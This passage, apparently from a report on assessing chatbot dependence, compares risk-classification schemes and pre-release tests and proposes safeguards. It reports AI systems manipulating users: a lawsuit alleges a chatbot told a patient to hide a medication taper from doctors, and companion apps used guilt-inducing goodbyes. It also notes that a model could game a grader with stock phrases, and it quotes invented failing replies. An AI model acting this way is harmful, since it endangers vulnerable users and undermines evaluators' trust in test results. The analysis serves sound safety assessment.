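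Measures meant to protect minors from distress can also cause it. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) calls the ban much needed, but several users described it as "absolute hell".

### The replacement test

Asking whether an equally capable substitute would end the distress helps separate the two kinds of loss. If Ana's app closed, she could switch to another that gave equally good advice, and she would probably stop thinking about the old one within a week. Ben would still miss the chatbot he considered a friend, even if he had a new one. Ainsworth's distinction between dependency and attachment in children works the same way.

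One weakness of the test is that some people miss a work assistant badly without being attached to it. A consultant whose assistant holds six years of notes on her clients, her health and her writing would be distressed for months if she had to switch to one that was just as capable but lacked those notes. Wu points out that the habits and expectations people build around one model may not transfer to an equally capable one.

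Most such cases can be settled by asking whether the user would still be distressed if the substitute had all the old conversations. If the consultant would not be, her problem is the difficulty of switching, and letting users export their data would largely solve it. A user who is attached to a companion can still be distressed even with the conversations intact. One user in Lai's sample wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," although the ChatGPT service continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o.

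It is also unclear whether "equally capable" covers warmth. If it does, a colder substitute isn't equally capable, and the user's distress may come from getting a worse product rather than losing a friend. Many protesters called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared the models and concluded that the difference was not in empathy. Users may have missed GPT-4o's manner more because it was familiar than because it was better. An assessor should at least ask what the user thinks the substitute would lack.

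Some users who are attached to a companion accept a substitute because they see it as the same companion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues analysed about 800 Reddit posts on endings with AI companions and found users who had moved a companion to another service, or partly "reincarnated" it there, using old chats and written descriptions of its personality. One user, however, kept loading archives of old conversations into new chats, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and described being addicted to the cycle. A company that offers exports should not assume that they will end every user's grief.

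De Freitas's work on caregiving suggests another reason a substitute may not help. Companions often express needs, so users can feel responsible for them as well as comforted by them. A new companion won't relieve a user's guilt about abandoning the old one.

The table lists answers to both questions for the three users of the companion app and for the consultant. These answers are guesses based on what is known about each person.

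| User | Would an equally capable substitute end the distress? | And if it had all the old conversations? | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | She would still be uneasy deciding alone |
| Ben | Probably not | Only if he believed it was the same friend | Grief |
| Chi | Probably, if any comforting chatbot will do | Yes | Chi would still have lost touch with friends |
| Consultant | No | Yes | Little, apart from learning the new product |

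Chi's row shows that the test detects attachment, not socio-emotional reliance in general, since Chi relies on the app for comfort but may not care which app provides it. Ana's row shows a more serious limit. A substitute would end her unease by letting her keep handing over decisions, so the main harm to her would continue. An assessor who treated a "yes" as reassuring would miss people like Ana, whose skills are at risk.

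The test is easy to add to a survey, but users can only predict how they would react. A company that plans to change models can get better evidence by surveying the same users before the change and again a month after it. Those who are still distressed after a month, despite having a capable substitute and all their old conversations, are probably attached to the old model.

### Deaths and lawsuits

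The most serious allegations concern people who still had access to their chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleged that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from offline activities before he died by suicide in 2024. The company settled that case and several others in 2026. The settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot caused his death. In CBS News's *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, another mother alleges that the design of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, led to her daughter's suicide.

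A suit from October 2026 concerns reliance on a chatbot for a task. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and told her to hide it from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026). They say she reduced her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death, as EconoTimes notes in *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026).

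Lawsuits aren't evidence of how often such harm happens, because families sue only over the worst outcomes. But families have alleged fatal harm from both kinds of use. If Wan's parents are right, trusting a wrong answer was enough to harm her, without any attachment to the chatbot. A scheme that ranked all task use as lower risk would have rated that conversation as safer.

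## Comparing ways to assign a risk class

An assessor has to turn evidence about a product's users into a risk class, which determines the tests and safeguards that follow. The most obvious method is to rank products by purpose, with emotional use above task use. The assessor could also score the two kinds of reliance separately, sort users into more than two types, check whether their reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing, or ask whether they would endorse it on reflection. The choice matters because the five methods would give quite different results for Ana, Ben and Chi.

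### Two exclusive categories

Under the simplest scheme, an assessor decides whether people's reliance on a product is mainly functional or mainly socio-emotional, and gives socio-emotional reliance the higher risk class. A small team can do this before launch and explain it to a regulator in one sentence. It also directs effort to where the more distressed users probably are. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of young adults in which using AI for socio-emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety, while using it for learning and exploration was associated with less of both and with less loneliness. Distress may well have led people to seek support, but a team that can do only one assessment this year still has a reason to start with the companion product.

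But many people rely on a chatbot in both ways. In *Dual Drivers of Emotional and Efficiency Needs*, Liu (2025) surveyed chatbot users and found that emotional needs and efficiency were both main drivers of reliance, with a balance that varied between groups. For example, a nurse might have a chatbot word 40 emails a month and also talk to it during five panic attacks. An assessor who classified her by her most frequent use would record functional reliance and not ask about the panic attacks. Classifying her under socio-emotional reliance instead would mean that nobody checked whether she could still write an email without it.

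Ranking task use lower also assumes that its harms are milder, which the allegations in the Wan family's lawsuit call into question.

### Two separate scores

An assessor can give the nurse separate scores for functional reliance (her emails) and socio-emotional reliance (her panic attacks) instead of choosing between them. A person or a product can then score high on both. The higher score could set the risk class, and the safety team could use both scores to decide what to test. Separate scores also prevent a high score on one type of reliance from being hidden by a moderate total, as Ana's was on LLM-D12.

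LLM-D12 has no cut-off, so a company that used it for this purpose would have to choose one. Suppose the company counts a subscale score of 24 or more out of 36 as high, which requires an average answer of 4 on a scale where 6 is strong agreement. Ana's 28 on the instrumental subscale and Ben's 31 on the relationship subscale both count as high. Chi, whose reliance is divided between the two subscales, scored 20 and 21 and falls below the cut-off. Lowering it to 20 would include Chi, but also the average British respondent, who scored about 21 on the instrumental subscale.

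A high functional score can even be a good sign. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* reports a study that surveyed students three times. Those who scored higher on AI dependence scored lower on experiential avoidance, the habit of avoiding unpleasant thoughts and feelings. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence were simply a way to avoid difficulty. One explanation the researchers offer, as a hypothesis, is that their scale identifies students who are busy with AI-supported coursework and so avoid that work less. If so, a company that restricted the tool for everyone with a high score could take it from people who use it to face their work.

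### More than two types

Some heavy use seems to be for neither help nor company. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, identified three types among the 334 self-reports of chatbot addiction mentioned earlier, all from Reddit:

- **Escapist roleplay** (125 entries). The person becomes immersed in fictional worlds, often with several characters. One user spent whole days writing prompts and reading about the characters, at the expense of schoolwork.
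- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 entries). The person is attached to the chatbot as if it were a real friend, relative or partner. Loneliness was common in these accounts.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 entries). The person can't stop asking open-ended questions, and may try to believe that this is productive.

The other 110 entries have no assigned type. Roleplay is the largest group among the entries with a type, although most research on chatbot dependence concerns companions.

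A two-way split can account for some of this by counting rabbit holes as functional reliance, since the person wants information. Rabbit holes then show that functional reliance can be compulsive. Of the nine rabbit-hole entries that mentioned any symptom, six described conflict with the rest of the person's life, compared with about a third of the entries of the other two types. Nine entries are too few to establish that rabbit holes are worse, but they do show that seeking information can be harmful.

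Using a chatbot to escape counts as socio-emotional reliance, even when the user feels nothing for the chatbot, because the user is managing feelings. For example, someone might role-play a hero for three hours to forget about a failed exam. A questionnaire about companionship could easily miss this person, because the chatbot supplies a fictional world and may never play a friend.

Entertainment fits neither the functional nor the socio-emotional category, since the detective-story player described at the start wants neither help nor comfort from the app. That is fine as long as the player can stop. But if the player starts losing sleep over the game and can't cut down, a two-way scheme has no category for the problem.

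Huang and colleagues studied the same four motives as Suh and colleagues: escape, social contact, practical use and entertainment. *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students* uses a scale with three statements for each motive, and a four-factor model fitted the students' answers acceptably, so escape and entertainment get separate scores. But the sample statements are less distinct than the names of the motives. The social contact statement is about using AI to avoid being alone, which is also a kind of escape, and the entertainment statement combines fun with relaxing, which is a way of managing a mood.

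Separating escape from social contact adds little when deciding how high the risk is, because both motives tend to predict dependence. In *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors*, they were the top predictors of AI dependence in all four machine-learning models. *Anxiety and Depression Associated With the Dependent Use of Generative AI* summarises a longitudinal study by Huang, in which anxious and depressed students later became more dependent mainly when they used AI for escape or social contact.

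Separating the two types of problem may matter more for deciding what would help. In the Reddit accounts, substitutes such as drawing, gaming and writing stories without AI helped nearly everyone with a roleplay problem who had tried them (18 of 19 entries). Spending more time with real people helped all four people with a companion problem who rated it, and none of the three with a roleplay problem. If the type made no difference, four successes and three failures would split this way by chance only once in 35 times. But the comparison rests on seven people, and Shen and colleagues compared several strategies, so one clear split is less surprising. A safety team could reasonably test the idea in a pilot.

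A more basic limit of the Reddit study as a source of risk classes is that the team searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked". The study therefore identifies types of trouble but doesn't cover people who use chatbots for the same purposes without trouble, so it can't show whether roleplay is riskier than companionship or just more popular. It also has no type for Ana, who hands over decisions but doesn't fall down rabbit holes.

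### Compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing reliance

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish task use from emotional use. When a person uses AI to make a decision, researchers have a fairly clear threshold for overreliance, which is accepting a wrong output. Comfort can't be wrong in that sense, and a threshold based on amount would require somebody to decide how much emotional support is too much. Nguyen and colleagues instead ask whether the reliance has become compulsive, exclusive or autonomy-reducing.

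They apply these criteria to emotional reliance, but an assessor could apply them to any purpose. The person in a rabbit hole is compulsive about information, and the detective-story player who can't stop is compulsive about a game. Ana's unease about deciding alone suggests that her autonomy is shrinking, although she feels nothing for the app. Ben meets none of the three criteria. Of the five schemes, only this one lets an assessor treat a devoted user as unremarkable and a detached one as a concern without first settling what either wanted.

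When assessing exclusivity, the assessor should ask whether the user has any human company. The interview themes in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) include AI partners that coexist with a human romantic relationship, and users who have several AI partners. Someone with five AI partners and no human company is not exclusive with any chatbot, but has only chatbots to turn to. However, a housebound widower may have only a chatbot for company because nobody visits. If the provider responds by limiting his conversations, it takes away that company without replacing it.

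Autonomy is even harder to judge from outside. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference isn't a problem in itself, and that adults sometimes choose relationships that give another person authority over them. In their framework, deference does harm when it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. So two people could hand over the same decisions, one after thinking it over and the other gradually, without deciding to, and only the second would be worse off.

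Some harms also fall outside the criteria. A user can be harmed by following one piece of dangerous advice, even if their reliance on the chatbot is not compulsive or exclusive and shows no sign of reduced autonomy. Ben would meet none of the three criteria, but he would still grieve if the company closed the app.

### Reliance the user would endorse

Asking the person is one way to tell whether their deference is chosen. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., January 2026), which sets out how Anthropic intends its models to behave, gives this test: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." Its example is someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. The situation changes if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. When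 someone relies on Claude for emotional support, the guidance is for Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support.

This test is attractive because it lets people decide for themselves what a good life is. Two programmers may ask for identical code every day. One runs a bakery and wants a working website, while the other is training for a job and hopes to pass an interview without help. Asking each of them one question would reveal this difference, which message counts and purpose labels would not show.

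However, Askell and colleagues wrote the test to guide replies within a conversation, and an assessor who uses it to assign a risk class has to find out what users would endorse. Thumbs-up ratings and expressions of regret are poor proxies for this, as the Claude data showed.

A deeper difficulty is that the chatbot may have shaped the perspective from which the user reflects. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk et al., 2025) develops this point. Traditional work on aligning AI with human goals assumes, for convenience, that those goals are stable and exist before the person meets the system. But a companion that someone talks to every night can change what that person wants. The paper therefore calls for "socioaffective" alignment, which means fitting an AI system to human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life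 influence each other.

By this argument, Ben may approve of his friendship with the chatbot because he has had it for a year. That isn't enough to dismiss his answer, because people also learn to value their human friends by having them. But it does affect when to ask. A company could ask new users what they would not want the app to replace, then ask again six months later, ideally after a week without it. Suppose Chi wrote at the start that the app should never take the place of friends, and now says that losing touch with them doesn't matter. The assessor could see that this change was worth discussing without deciding which answer reflected the real Chi.

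### Objections to treating attachment as a fault

This leaves open whether affection for a chatbot should raise anyone's risk class. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Arianna Manzini and colleagues discuss what would make such relationships appropriate. They accept that users may reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an assistant looks like, so they propose only a minimal standard that leaves people room to explore different answers. They also analyze the choices developers make.

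Defenders of companionship can build on this by citing Nguyen and colleagues, who do not promote the products but grant that attachment, intimacy or affection towards an AI can be meaningful without undermining well-being or autonomy. If so, raising Ben's risk class because he is fond of his companion treats an unusual taste as a symptom, when missing a dog would not be treated as one. Defenders can add that the label itself does damage, because an app that keeps hinting that a man's friendship is unhealthy may make him ashamed of something that was doing him good.

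The comparison with a dog fails in one respect, because no company can change a dog's personality overnight or sell its memories of Ben. This is a problem with Ben's situation, which isn't his fault. An assessor can accept the defenders' argument about users and still raise the product's risk class, because a company whose users are attached to its characters has more power to hurt them than a company that sells spreadsheets. For example, an assessor could say that the company might owe users notice before it changes a character, without suggesting that they should feel differently.

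The same reasoning applies to designs that exploit the bond. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed people who tried to delete their accounts, warning that they would lose "the love that we shared", among other things. One user called it manipulative. The message should count against the product even if every user who saw it had been content.

### Ana, Ben and Chi under each scheme

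The table applies the schemes to the three users, with separate rows for the three addiction types and the four motives. We assume that socio-emotional reliance, escape and social motives put a user in the higher risk class, and we use the cut-off of 24 for LLM-D12.

| Scheme | Ana | Ben | Chi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two exclusive categories | Functional: lower class | Socio-emotional: higher class | Lower in the homework months, higher now |
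| Two separate scores | High functional score: higher class | High socio-emotional score: higher class | High on neither: lower class |
| Three types of addiction | No type fits: lower class | No type, since nothing else in his life has suffered: lower class | Closest to pseudosocial companion: higher class |
| Four motives | Practical: lower class | Social: higher class | Mainly escape: higher class |
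| Quality of reliance | Autonomy-reducing: higher class | None of the three qualities: lower class | Probably exclusive, perhaps compulsive: higher class |
| Endorsement on reflection | Depends on whether she wants to decide for herself | Probably endorses it: lower class | Might endorse the comfort but not the lost friendships |

Only the quality test puts Ana and Chi in the higher risk class and leaves Ben in the lower one. The comparison unfairly favors this test, because the descriptions of all three already include what is happening outside the app, which a real assessor would have to find out.

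If Ana is not flagged, nobody tests whether the app keeps offering to decide for her, and she may not discover what she has lost until the app is down. If Chi is not flagged, more time passes, and old friends become harder to call the longer Chi waits. The harm from wrongly flagging Ben depends on what the company does next. A short question about how things are going would take him half a minute. If the company makes his companion colder or cuts his evenings with it short, he loses part of a friendship and may move to an app with no safeguards. A company can therefore tolerate many more false flags when a flag leads to a question than when it leads to a restriction.

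### Agreement, data and relabelling

Two assessors will agree on a product's category much more easily if they go by its marketing than if they have to decide what each user mainly wants. Shen and colleagues had three people code the Reddit entries independently. Agreement across the coding as a whole was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.78 once they dropped posts that discussed addiction only in general. Many accounts mixed roleplay with companionship, and the coders settled each one's main type by discussion, which a company with one assessor and a deadline can't do.

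Scores avoid this problem, because anyone who adds up Ana's answers will get 28. But her answers may vary by chance from one sitting to the next. Her score is four points above the cut-off, and scores typically vary by about that much between two sittings, so she could drop into the lower class next week without having changed.

Trained coders who read transcripts agreed fairly well on the quality of reliance, but least well on compulsive return, one of the signs an assessor would most want to identify. Assessors may be least consistent when they judge endorsement. One might accept Chi's statement that the app is a comfort, and another might press Chi about the friends.

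The schemes that identify more of the people at risk also need more data. An assessor can assign exclusive categories from a product page or a sample of conversations. Assigning two scores requires a survey, and measuring the four motives adds 12 questions. To judge quality, the assessor has to know about users' sleep, friends and failed attempts to cut down, most of which never appear in a log. Endorsement requires answers from the same people at two times, so an assessor can use it on a new product only by running a pilot.

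Developers have a motive to avoid the higher risk class, and mutually exclusive categories make this easy. A company that sells a companion can rename it a planner, as Marlow's maker might. If the assessor goes by use instead of marketing, the company can add functional features to lower the emotional share of use. Suppose an app has 10,000 conversations a month, of which 7,000 are emotional. The company adds a calendar and a homework helper, and users make 20,000 short requests to them each month. The emotional share falls from 70% to 23%, so the product now counts as mainly functional, even though users still have as many emotional conversations with it as before.

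Even an honest label may soon be out of date. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University article about a team studying how attachments to AI develop, reports that many users of general-purpose tools turn to them for social and emotional support within a few days, but it gives no figures. If this is right, OpenAI's study of established heavy users began too late to capture much of the shift toward emotional use.

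Relabelling a product doesn't change its risk class if the scheme gives every product both scores, or asks every product's users the same questions about control, other people and their own judgement. It would be sensible to let the answers about quality set the class, and to use the two scores to decide whether the safety team should focus on lost skills, the loss of a companion, or both. Endorsement would help in cases like Ana's, where the evidence is ambiguous. The safety of the advice needs testing in every class, because one harmful answer can hurt someone who isn't dependent at all.

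A developer could still avoid a higher risk class by not surveying its users. If it never asks them about lost sleep or lost friends, it will have no users on record as compulsive or exclusive, and its product will look safer than one whose maker did ask. The assessor can remove that incentive by refusing to give the lower class to any product whose maker has not collected these answers.

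## Testing the model's behaviour and choosing safeguards

Surveys and logs reveal a problem only after some users already have it, but a company can test the chatbot before launch. Usually, another language model plays a user like Ana or Chi, and a grader checks whether the chatbot's replies push that user towards relying on it more. Such a test can't show who will become dependent, but it covers what the model writes, which is the part of the risk that the company controls most directly.

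### What OpenAI and Anthropic measure

OpenAI publishes figures specifically on emotional reliance. The standard tests, including the one introduced in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, grade only the last reply in a fixed conversation. In a newer version, a simulated user reacts to each reply and tries to draw out a bad one, and the score is the share of all the model's replies that comply with OpenAI's emotional reliance policy. The table gives scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety document published in August, and from a separate emotional reliance test with stricter rules for users under 18.

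| Model | Simulated conversations | Under-18 test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 96.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 96.5% | 92.7% |

The share of replies in simulated conversations that broke the policy rose from 1.1% for the June version to 3.9% for the August version. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this test, and saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance when it tried the new model on live traffic. It also built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so replies in ordinary conversations should break the policy much less often.

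A model looks better when it is scored per reply than per conversation. Suppose a conversation has 20 replies, each with an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the policy. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.961^20, about 45%, so more than half of conversations would contain a breach. At the June rate, about a fifth would. The real shares are probably lower, because breaches tend to cluster in the same conversations, but an assessor should ask for the per-conversation figure as well.

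thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier model's system card, makes a more basic objection: these tests ask only whether the model violated a policy, and not whether the reply helps or harms the user. If Chi writes that all the old friends have gone quiet, and the model answers with a polite sentence about reaching out to others, the reply complies. Chi may still close the app feeling worse.

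OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both kinds of test.

Anthropic concentrates on risks other than reliance. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has mental health sections on suicide and self-harm and on disordered eating, but none on reliance. *Protecting well-being of users*, Anthropic's post about its safeguards, covers self-harm and sycophancy, the second of which is relevant to people who ask Claude to judge their quarrels. However, Claude's constitution sets a standard for acceptable reliance, and an assessor would learn more from a figure for how often Claude meets it.

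Neither OpenAI's August document nor Anthropic's card has a section on functional reliance. The closest test is OpenAI's check for factual errors on difficult medical, legal and financial questions, where GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's. That result suggests Ana would get sounder advice, but it doesn't show whether the model would leave any of the decisions to her.

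This omission matters more for agents, which act on a user's behalf, because someone could hand most of their correspondence to an agent without typing anything that looks like dependence. OpenAI's "dots", for example, are always-on agents that handle recurring work and follow up by text message and email. OpenAI tested whether malicious emails could hijack them and whether they stay within their permissions, but the tests it added for dots don't cover reliance.

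### How a multi-turn test works

A public benchmark from the MIT Media Lab and other institutions covers behaviour relevant to both kinds of reliance. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, describe how it works:

1. Each test starts from one observable behaviour. If the behaviour is desirable, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, the model passes by showing it. If the behaviour is harmful, such as encouraging excessive engagement, the model passes by avoiding it.
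2. A language model writes three scenarios for each behaviour, and each scenario gets a teenage and an adult version. A scenario specifies who the user is, what the user wants, and a hidden aim of making the tested model fail.
3. A simulated user talks with the tested model for six turns. It adapts to the replies, but at certain turns it has to do something specific, such as push back or reveal an important fact.
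4. A judge, which is another language model, reads the whole conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.
5. The results become passes and failures, and the share of passes is the model's score.

With 809 behaviours, three scenarios, two age groups and ten tested models, this came to 48,540 conversations.

In one scenario, a learner wants the model to choose between a design course and a programming course for them. On the third turn, the learner might mention that enrolment closes soon. The model passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests. This tests functional reliance and would suit Ana's app well. The same procedure works for testing reliance on the model for company and comfort. The replies below and the second scenario are invented.

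| Situation | Failing reply | Passing reply |
|---|---|---|
| A learner with a deadline wants the model to choose a course | "Take programming. It pays better, and you can enrol tonight." | "You have time for one question. Which course would you still want to be doing in March if the pay were equal?" |
| A user plans to skip a friend's birthday to stay in and chat | "Stay with me. They don't understand you the way I do." | "We can talk tomorrow, but the party is only tonight. What's putting you off?" |

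The replies that pass are still useful to the learner. A reply of "only you can decide that" would avoid choosing for the learner but would not help them.

The ten models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful ones in 53.1%. These rates cover areas ranging from privacy to physical health, and the simulated user was trying to make the model fail, so they don't measure how often the models encourage dependence.

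### How far to trust an automated grader

Human experts checked some of the judge's decisions in ImpactBench, and the majority of them agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases, or five out of six. If the judge got one-sixth of passes and one-sixth of failures wrong, a model that truly passed 95% of tests would score 80% (five-sixths of the 95% plus one-sixth of the 5%), and one that truly passed 65% would score 60%. Such errors would shrink a real gap of 30 points to 20, making good and bad models look more alike.

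A model that truly passed 65% would score 60%. Such errors shrink a real 30-point gap between good and bad models to 20 points.

Consistent errors are worse than random ones because averaging doesn't remove them. A judge biased towards a warm tone will favour flattering companions. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional companions in Chinese and English, tries to avoid this by separating warmth from substance, on the grounds that a single empathy score rewards the sycophancy a good companion should resist. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom. A safety team that graded replies only for empathy might have picked one of them.

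Stock phrases can also mislead a judge that looks for a good behaviour. For example, a model could probably pass a test for encouraging human contact by ending every reply with "and do talk to your friends". A company should therefore have people read some of the passes as well as the failures, and ask whether each reply would have helped the user.

Six turns may also be too few. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite an evaluation of 15 models whose performance on ordinary writing and coding tasks fell by about 39% when people gave the instructions over several turns.

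Chi's drift took months, so no test of this length could reproduce it. A company can get somewhat closer by starting the simulated user with a long history in which Chi already turns to the chatbot before anyone else.

### Warm phrasing and reluctant goodbyes

Some features of a chatbot's style appeal most to the people a company should worry about. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and a parent of each, two conversations in which a chatbot helps a student whose group ignored his or her ideas. In the relational version, the chatbot claims to care, promises to be there "no matter what happens", and says it is proud of the student. In the transparent version, it is kind but mentions that AI doesn't experience feelings, and refers to what many students go through. The adolescents rated both versions on five-point scales.

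| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 |

More adolescents preferred the relational chatbot, and parents were more likely than their children to prefer the transparent one. Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both.

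Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but the average ratings fit that conclusion poorly. The ratings differ more for helpfulness than for trust, and the researchers count the difference in trust as real. A company that adopts the transparent style should expect some young users to find it less useful.

The experiment measured first impressions, not reliance. The adolescents read conversations presented as someone else's, and each style appeared in only one conversation. The conversations also differed in content. The transparent chatbot explained why groups overlook good ideas and addressed the student's fear of seeming annoying, while the relational one mostly offered sympathy, so it is unclear which difference made adolescents feel closer. If it was the promise to be there at any time, a company could drop the promise and keep the sympathy.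 Testing versions that differ in only one feature would settle this fairly cheaply.

Replies to goodbyes are easier to test and restrict, because a companion has no good reason to stop a user from leaving. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotionally manipulative replies when users tried to end a conversation. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). In others, the character described physically holding the user back, as if leaving required permission. In a sample of the general population, such replies significantly increased engagement.

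People who stay longer after a clingy message aren't necessarily becoming dependent, and some may answer only out of politeness. De Freitas predicts that these messages will work better on people who are already attached, since they have more to lose when the companion seems upset, but this still needs testing. Meanwhile, a company can have simulated users say goodbye at different points, including after a long and affectionate conversation. It can then count the replies that plead, accuse or ask one more question, leaving out simple farewells such as "Sleep well".

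### Safeguards for tasks and decisions

A chatbot can ask for the user's own tentative answer before giving advice. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. In the fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had asked for hints later did better on their own than those who had asked for answers. But people chose what to ask for, so the hints may not have caused the difference, and the finding may not apply to personal decisions such as whether to leave a partner.

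The prompt can backfire. It would hinder an office worker with dyslexia every morning, even though they have good reasons for handing over the writing. Ana might type the first thing that came to mind to get past it. She might also decide properly and then ask whether she had decided correctly, in which case she would make two requests instead of one and remain just as uneasy about deciding alone. It seems better to let users choose which decisions they want to keep making, and to prompt them only about those.

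High-stakes advice needs a different safeguard, because one wrong answer about medication can do immediate harm. The chatbot can check the facts, flag uncertainty, and refer the user to a pharmacist before anything irreversible happens. OpenAI's lower error rates are evidence that models can answer such questions more accurately, but they are weaker evidence of fewer injuries, since people may check less as a chatbot gets better. Suppose 5% of its advice is wrong and users catch half of the errors, so 2.5% of the advice misleads them. If the error rate falls by 60%, to 2%, but users now catch only a tenth of the errors, 1.8% of the advice still misleads them, a drop of only 28%.

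### Safeguards for comfort and company

Encouraging human contact is the best-supported safeguard against socio-emotional reliance. In an experiment mentioned earlier, daily texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. But the experiment tested human contact itself, and a chatbot's suggestion to seek contact may not lead to any. Someone with no friends left to call may take the suggestion as a reproach.

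Timing and tone probably matter too. Suppose Ben's companion has been chatting warmly with him for an hour when he mentions that he has felt hopeless since his father's funeral. If the next reply is a formal paragraph with a helpline number, he may conclude that he said something wrong and avoid the subject in future. The companion could instead continue the conversation by asking whether he is safe and who else knew his father well. If he is in danger, it should give the number plainly and keep talking.

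OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. These are easy to add and hardly intrusive, but session length may not be a good trigger, since Milton and colleagues found that frequency of use was the better sign of self-described dependence. A timer would interrupt a student revising for three hours but miss someone who opens the app 30 times a day for a minute of reassurance. The reminder should also come from the app rather than the character, because if the character says it will be waiting, the break becomes another goodbye in which it seems reluctant to let the user go.

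Limits for minors can cover the style of conversation, the time spent or access itself. OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. Kim and colleagues' results support limiting relational language for minors, because the adolescents most attracted to it tend to have weaker relationships elsewhere. For the same reason, those adolescents lose the most from a sudden ban, as some Character.AI users did. They may also lie about their age or move to an app with fewer safeguards. A company that withdraws a feature from existing young users should do so gradually and tell them where else to find support.

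Advance notice of a persona change gives attached users time to say goodbye and save their conversations. The research on Replika and GPT-4o shows that sudden changes cause distress, but it doesn't show the extent to which notice reduces it. The extra sadness in the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that notice can also prolong the distress. The company should make the announcement itself, because a character that counts down to its own end would make users feel responsible for saving it. The company should also keep the old persona available for a while after the new one arrives, if it can.

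### Responding in steps

Applying every safeguard to everyone would annoy Ben and still not do enough for Chi. Nguyen and colleagues argue for graduated responses based on recurring and compounding patterns rather than isolated signals. In their transcripts, the meaning of a behaviour depended on what accompanied it, such as distress, deference or a lack of other support. For example, the compliment "you understand me best" is more worrying when the user has also stopped seeing people than when they have a full life.

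The companion app could use steps like these, which are only an illustration:

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| A single affectionate or needy message | Reply as usual |
| One sign that recurs over several weeks, such as asking the app to make every decision | Ask the user how things are going, and offer optional settings such as decide-first prompts |
| Several signs together, such as nightly comfort-seeking, failed attempts to cut down and less contact with friends | Encourage contact with particular people the user has mentioned, stop features that prolong sessions, and offer human support |
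| Immediate danger, such as a suicide plan or an intention to stop essential medication | Respond at once, whatever the history |

Ben would stay on the first step. Ana would reach the second because of her decisions, although she has never written anything affectionate to the app. Chi would reach the third, but only if the company asked about friends and attempts to cut down, because the logs might not include either.

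Many of an automated detector's flags may be false, so the early steps have to be harmless to users flagged by mistake. The steps should also be reversible. If Chi starts calling friends again and the nightly conversations stop, the app should go back to normal without Chi having to ask. If the company records which step each user is on, it should keep that record away from anyone whose job is to increase engagement.

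### What to watch after release

Tests before release and measurements afterwards can lead a company to different conclusions about a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* explains that the company's tests are close to a worst case, often using very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models, while live measurements show how common a problem is and pick up changes in what users do. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor on the simulated self-harm test, but OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies on live traffic and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

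Live measurements should cover the safeguards as well as the model. Signs of trouble include users leaving straight after a referral and not returning, users rephrasing a request until a decide-first prompt goes away, and users mentioning distress less often. The last could mean that users feel better, or that they have learned not to bring it up.

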